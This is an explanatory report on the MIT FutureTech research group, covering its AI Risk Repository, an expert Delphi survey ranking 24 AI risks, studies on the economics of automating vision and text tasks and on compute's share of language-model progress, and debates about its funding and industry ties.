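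**Science and industry.** Ana Trišović, a research scientist, studies how scientists use AI. Joseph Emmens, a postdoc, is studying whether AI will speed up discovery enough to transform economic growth. Nur Ahmed, now an affiliate professor, was a FutureTech postdoc when he, Thompson and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech published an article in *Science* on industry's growing influence over AI research.

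The largest departure from the original subject is the work on AI risk, which has its own staff, website and partner university.

### How a computing group came to catalogue AI risks

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks that others have described. FutureTech runs it through the MIT AI Risk Initiative, together with researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia.

The AI risk work is probably in the group more because of people and money than because of Thompson's original question. Slattery, who has a doctorate in information systems from the University of New South Wales, was at FutureTech by 2023. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* lists Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist with a Queensland doctorate, as project director. Michael Noetel, also at Queensland, specialises in systematic reviews and expert surveys. They knew how to combine a scattered literature,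 which requires no training in chips or economics. The subject also suited a funder that gave grants for work on AI risk.

Sherry and Thompson had built their history of algorithms from textbooks and papers, and the AI Risk Repository applies much the same approach to warnings about AI. The team took existing frameworks, which are documents that classify the risks of AI, and extracted every risk with a quotation and page number. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) gives a total of over 700 risks from 43 frameworks. By June 2026 the number of risks had passed 1,700.

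The team sorted the entries using two taxonomies. One classifies risks by how, when and why they occur. The other classifies them by subject, with seven domains, such as misinformation, and 23 subdomains, such as false or misleading information. A company can use the subdomains as a checklist, and a researcher can see which ones get little attention in the literature.

Each entry in the database is a passage from a document, so a danger described in several frameworks can be counted more than once. The growth from 700 to 1,700 entries therefore reflects how much people have written about AI risk, and how much of that writing the team has covered, more than how dangerous AI has become. The database also does not show which risks matter most.

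Other projects fill some of the gaps. Simon Mylius, a systems engineer, leads work on a tracker that classifies over 1,400 reported incidents. The team also works with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to map which risks more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents cover. The Initiative reports that its website has had over 370,000 users and its work over 360 citations, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, based its framework of controls partly on the repository.

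### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to rank the risks. Experts in such a study answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers. This lets them learn from one another without a senior or talkative person dominating the discussion.

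The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be over five years. They also said which sectors and groups were most vulnerable, who was responsible for acting, and how concerned they were overall. For each risk they considered a future with no further intervention and one with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable, cost-effective measures.

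The experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks with no further intervention, but for only five with pragmatic mitigations. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), leads with the danger, but it is just as striking that the experts apparently believed affordable measures would bring the other 13 risks below 10%.

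They expected the most severe harm from five sources:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks
- competition between developers or countries
- the concentration of power
- sophisticated false information

Thompson called it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas, and said such risks would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. An expert could expect a very expensive cyberattack and still think mass deaths extremely unlikely.

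The experts also chose to specialise in AI risk, so they are probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general. Repeated rounds can correct one person's mistake, but not a bias that most of the panel shares. The researchers also warned against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and one kind of harm can lead to another.

The answers about responsibility are closer to the group's work in economics. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They expected users and the public to suffer most of the harm, with little power to prevent it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and expect those who could prevent it to spend too little on doing so. Slattery drew the same conclusion, arguing that competition gives companies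 and governments little reason to slow down, so laws and treaties may be necessary. In its next project, the team will check public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses match the experts' level of concern.

### Workshops, the annual conference and Carnegie Mellon

After the 2022 launch workshop, MIT FutureTech held smaller, invitation-only meetings. One brought together computer scientists, engineers and economists to discuss scaling laws and what they mean for automation. Others covered AI in science and the economics of automation.

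Slattery's hiring notice of December 2023 cited the scaling workshop's write-up as background for a postdoc project on which skills larger models would acquire and which jobs they could then automate. Another project addressed a disagreement between computer scientists, who point to how quickly AI systems improve, and economists, who point to bottlenecks, such as other scarce inputs, that could limit the gains. The postdoc would find out which bottlenecks actually slow automation.

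The same notice included joint work with Fleming and Christophe Combemale, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to study whole business processes. Most studies of automation treat tasks as separate and assess whether a machine can do each one, but the benefit of automating one task can depend on the others. In an office where four clerks prepare loan files and one manager approves them, the manager may be the bottleneck. Automating the approvals would then let the office handle more loans, while automating the preparation would only lengthen the manager's queue. FutureTech later announced a research collaboration with Carnegie Mellon on AI's effects on labour, which probably grew out of this project.

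The annual conference reaches a wider audience. The 2025 conference was titled "How Fast will AI Automation Happen?", and the group reported record attendance without giving a number. The programme included policymakers as well as researchers, so the conference also presented the group's main question to people who might use the answer. It is harder to tell whether any of these events brought in staff. Invitation-only workshops mostly attract established researchers, who are more likely to become co-authors or affiliates than to apply for a one-year post.

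## What the group has found and how its work has been judged

FutureTech aims to measure how fast AI gains new capabilities and what happens when people adopt them. It has done better on the first. Its papers estimate what AI can do, what it costs and where its progress comes from, but none of the three main studies tracks what happened to workers at firms that adopted AI.

### Which vision tasks are worth automating

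Most earlier research on AI and jobs measured "exposure", meaning whether AI might be able to do a task. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a firm would save money by using AI for the task. They limited the study to computer vision, where researchers understood the costs better.

The team started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and hand-picked 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as interpreting medical scans. Workers who knew the tasks said how accurate a replacement system would have to be. The team used that accuracy and the complexity of the task to estimate how much data and computing the system would need. It then added the cost of engineers and compared the total with five years of workers' pay, for firms of different sizes.

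The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage is about 6% of their work, which costs about $14,000 a year in wages. A system that took over the checking would save about $95,000 over five years, including benefits and discounting future savings at the paper's rate of 5% a year. But a full vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or nearly $2.9 million over the same period, before any spending on data or computing. Even the paper's "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, costs about $720,000, so the bakery would lose money however well the system worked. A company with a little over 150 bakers would roughly break even on the full system, because the engineering costs the same however many bakers there are.

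Across US businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. The tasks worth automating made up 23% of pay for vision tasks and 0.4% of all pay. Thompson told Rai (2024) that he expected more automation in retail and health care than in construction, mining or real estate.

The cost estimates are the easiest part of the study to criticize. The engineering cost for all 420 tasks comes from one earlier project, which forecast a time series and did not involve vision. About 40% of the tasks also required more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the cost formula. Svanberg and colleagues anticipated the first problem and varied their assumptions one at a time. Cutting engineering costs by four-fifths raised the 23% to no more than 33%, and the bare-bones version raised it to 49%. On accuracy,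 they found that other formulas did not change the result substantially, but they later warned that the choice of formula can matter more. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the finding that fixed costs prevent a lot of automation holds up well.

The paper also tested its measures against unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, slightly more than the best rival measure. This is weak support, because the paper also cites a survey in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI, so vision systems can hardly have caused much of the unemployment that the measures explain.

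The 23% describes prices in 2022 and 2023 and is now history. In the paper's simulations, half of vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs halved every year, while at a 10% annual fall the share would still be below half in 2042. Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, point out that a general-purpose model, which a firm pays for by use, is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system. For tasks that need no private data, the bare-bones estimate is probably now the better guide. (Their commentary also refers to about 1,000 vision tasks, more than twice the number in the 2024 paper.)

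A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), nevertheless found that only about 11% of pay for vision tasks was worth automating at the firm level. It considers partial as well as full automation and counts only the share of each task that depends on vision, so its estimate does not show that AI became more expensive, or what the 2024 method would give at today's prices.

Both papers found much more automation when many firms share a system. In the 2024 study, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay for vision work would be worth automating if one system did each task for the whole economy. A company selling AI as a service could spread its costs that way, but Svanberg and colleagues expected progress to be slow because customers are hard to win and often reluctant to share their data. Thompson, Wensu Li, Danial Lashkari and Christina Qiu of the University of Miami have since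 built fixed costs into a broader model of automation. According to MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment*, the model predicts that large firms will automate first and that gains in output will level off as automatable tasks run out.

### How much of AI progress comes from compute

The future cost of AI depends partly on whether better models require more compute or only better methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated the effects of compute and methods using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They also separated methods shared across the field from the "secret sauce" of individual developers.

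For each model they collected its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They then fitted this equation, where *y* is the share of questions a model gets right:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the model effect is the remainder. Multiplying compute by ten raised the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer type, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

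| Comparison | Equivalent or actual increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress between the first and last periods | 7.5 times |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | about 60 times |
| Efficient compared with inefficient models from the same developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 times |
| Actual compute of the top model, first to last period | nearly 5,000 times |

The last row explains the headline result. Developers had their own advantages, but compute grew so much that it accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This agrees with Thompson's argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that progress had depended on rapidly growing compute. Methods mattered much more away from the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold.

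The frontier result comes from comparing two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, so the score rose by less than the equation predicts from the extra compute alone. With a more efficient model at the end of the comparison, methods would probably have accounted for more of the gain. The study also excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, because the team had no data on that compute. By late 2026 this is a serious gap in a study of the frontier. Mertens and colleagues report that adding the ten excluded reasoning models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

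OpenAI and some other companies do not publish their training compute, so the team used outside estimates. It repeated the analysis without those estimates and again found that scale mattered most. The 60-fold efficiency advantage may come partly from uncounted compute and from training on material resembling the test. A small model can learn from a larger "teacher", and the study counts this as part of the secret sauce without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. The team published its data and code, so other researchers can check how much these choices matter.

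### Whether automation arrives abruptly or broadly

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked how improvements in language models reach ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at certain tasks to nearly always succeeding, and workers get little warning. In a "rising tide", success rates rise gradually across most tasks at once.

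To tell them apart, the team looked at how success changes with the time a task takes a person. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a small improvement suddenly makes a narrow band of longer tasks feasible. If it falls slowly, the same improvement helps a little with tasks of all lengths.

The team first used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected up to two realistic examples of each task and gave every example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. The study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

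| Quality without edits | Success across all models | Projection for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

AI models' success rates were only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, which, like the small effect of task length, fits a "rising tide" in which AI improves across many tasks at once.

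METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had found a pattern closer to crashing waves. In its data, success rates fell four times as steeply as tasks got longer. Starting from 60% success, a task ten times as long would bring the rate down to about 34%, compared with 53% in the FutureTech study. METR used research and software tasks, some lasting only seconds. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and still found a steep slope. They also calculated that errors in workers' estimates of task length could explain the gap only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. They concluded that the gap most likely came from the kind of work, since METR's tasks more often have one right answer.

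That is a reasonable reply, but the survey's design may also flatten the slope. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models did not have to find documents, edit files or deal with colleagues over several days, which is much of what makes a long job hard. The team notes that the word limit should have hurt performance on long tasks and so made the slope steeper. That answers the objection about length, but the missing steps could still flatten the slope. The study is good evidence about written answers to well-specified requests but weaker evidence about whole projects.

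The paper also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The team rightly prefers to measure changes in the success rate itself. Success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so even a tiny improvement in success produces a huge increase in length. The 2030 projections assume that progress continues at its recent pace, and the team treats them as a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow.

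### Thompson's public position

Thompson's public view has changed little since 2024, when Stackpole reported the vision study's conclusion that AI would displace many workers, but gradually. In their Fortune commentary of 20 November 2026, Thompson and Saccocio argue that firms will use AI when it is cheaper than a person, and that this will happen "task by task and firm by firm". Thompson also said on a CSAIL podcast, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that researchers' estimates of how much more productive AI is making people are "pretty small".

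In the commentary, checking and correction count as part of the work of using a model. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, a model's answer takes 20 minutes to check, and one answer in three is unusable. The worker spends 20 minutes checking each answer and an hour redoing the task when the answer is unusable. That averages 40 minutes per task, so the model saves only a third of the time even though two-thirds of its answers are usable.

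Automation can raise wages as well as lower them. Satellite navigation reduced the expertise that taxi drivers needed, and their pay fell. Software took over routine checking from proofreaders, which left them with more demanding work and higher pay.

The claim that change will be gradual is most open to doubt when it is applied to how firms adopt AI, rather than to what AI can do. If a firm switches once AI becomes the cheaper option, slow improvement in AI can still change that firm suddenly. In computer vision, firms would reach that point at different times because the fixed costs favour large ones. Language models have lower fixed costs, so many firms could reach it at about the same time, even if the technology improves as steadily as FutureTech found.

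In July 2026 Thompson signed "We Must Act Now", a statement with a more urgent tone. Poets&Quants (2026) lists him among the signatories, who at first numbered more than 200, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The statement itself asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

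The two positions are compatible if "gradual" means several years. The Industrial Revolution took generations, so a ten-year change would be extremely fast by comparison but still give workers some warning. *Crashing Waves* makes almost the same case for acting now, arguing that governments have several years to prepare. The two positions would conflict if Thompson expected language models to spread as slowly as vision systems do in the 2024 study's more cautious simulations, which run into the 2040s. The commentary does not give a date, and even a rough one would make its advice to businesses and governments much more useful.

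### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's grants

In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the group's work was worth $16.7 million, the total of Open Philanthropy's first three grants. The critic cited two papers, one of them from 2020, and argued that they had serious limitations and did little for AI safety. The critic thought it fair to judge the results as safety research because the money came from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

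A defender, who disclosed ties to FutureTech, replied that the grants were for modelling trends in AI and computing, which helps safety only indirectly. Open Philanthropy had not funded either paper, and the grants ran for several years, so much of the work they paid for had not yet started or been published. Another commenter agreed that the two papers were of little use for reducing catastrophic risk but praised other work by Thompson, including a study of algorithmic progress in language models with researchers from Epoch AI. The critic accepted that old papers might not reflect the grants' impact but maintained that a group's past work is some evidence of what its future work will be like. The critic also added a link to the defender's reply.

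The defender was right that the two papers were a poor test of the grants. But the critic's question was reasonable, because a funder with a safety programme could have funded work that directly makes AI systems safer. *Crashing Waves*, which acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support, is a fairer test because it provides the kind of forecast the grants described. The AI Risk Repository is even closer to the programme's purpose. Whether either reduces the danger depends on what governments and AI companies do with it, which is much harder to measure than the number of papers.

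### Policymakers, Google and other companies

MIT FutureTech reports that the bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence cited its research in its policy recommendations. The group's one-line announcement does not name the study or the recommendation it supported. A citation shows that the work reached people who advise Congress, but it may not have changed their advice.

FutureTech also reaches policymakers through the AI for the Economy Forum in Washington, which it hosted with Google. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* describes the event as a discussion of how to support workers and spread AI's benefits. Google sells AI and has an interest in how governments respond to job losses, so the partnership raises a question about FutureTech's independence. Telling policymakers that automation will be gradual could make strict regulation seem less urgent.

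The group and its collaborators have other ties to technology companies. Google is hosting the MIT economist David Autor for a three-year fellowship on AI and work. Autor wrote the research on expertise and wages with Thompson and commented on *Crashing Waves*. Guy Ben-Ishai, who led economic policy research at Google, is a senior fellow at FutureTech. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for *Beyond AI Exposure*, and one of its five authors, Brian Goehring, works for IBM. *Crashing Waves* received funding from "a technology company" that it does not name.

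However, the results do not read like advertising. A company that sells AI to businesses would be unlikely to announce that vision tasks accounting for three-quarters of the pay for such work were not worth automating, although the same study's case for shared AI services suits such a company better. The prediction that models will do most text-based tasks by 2030 is not especially reassuring either. None of these sources shows that Google, IBM or any other company influenced a result.

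Funders can also affect research without changing the results, by making some questions easier to fund than others. Thompson knows this problem well, having co-written the *Science* article on industry's growing influence over AI research. Naming the company that funded *Crashing Waves* would let readers judge what interest that company has in the findings.
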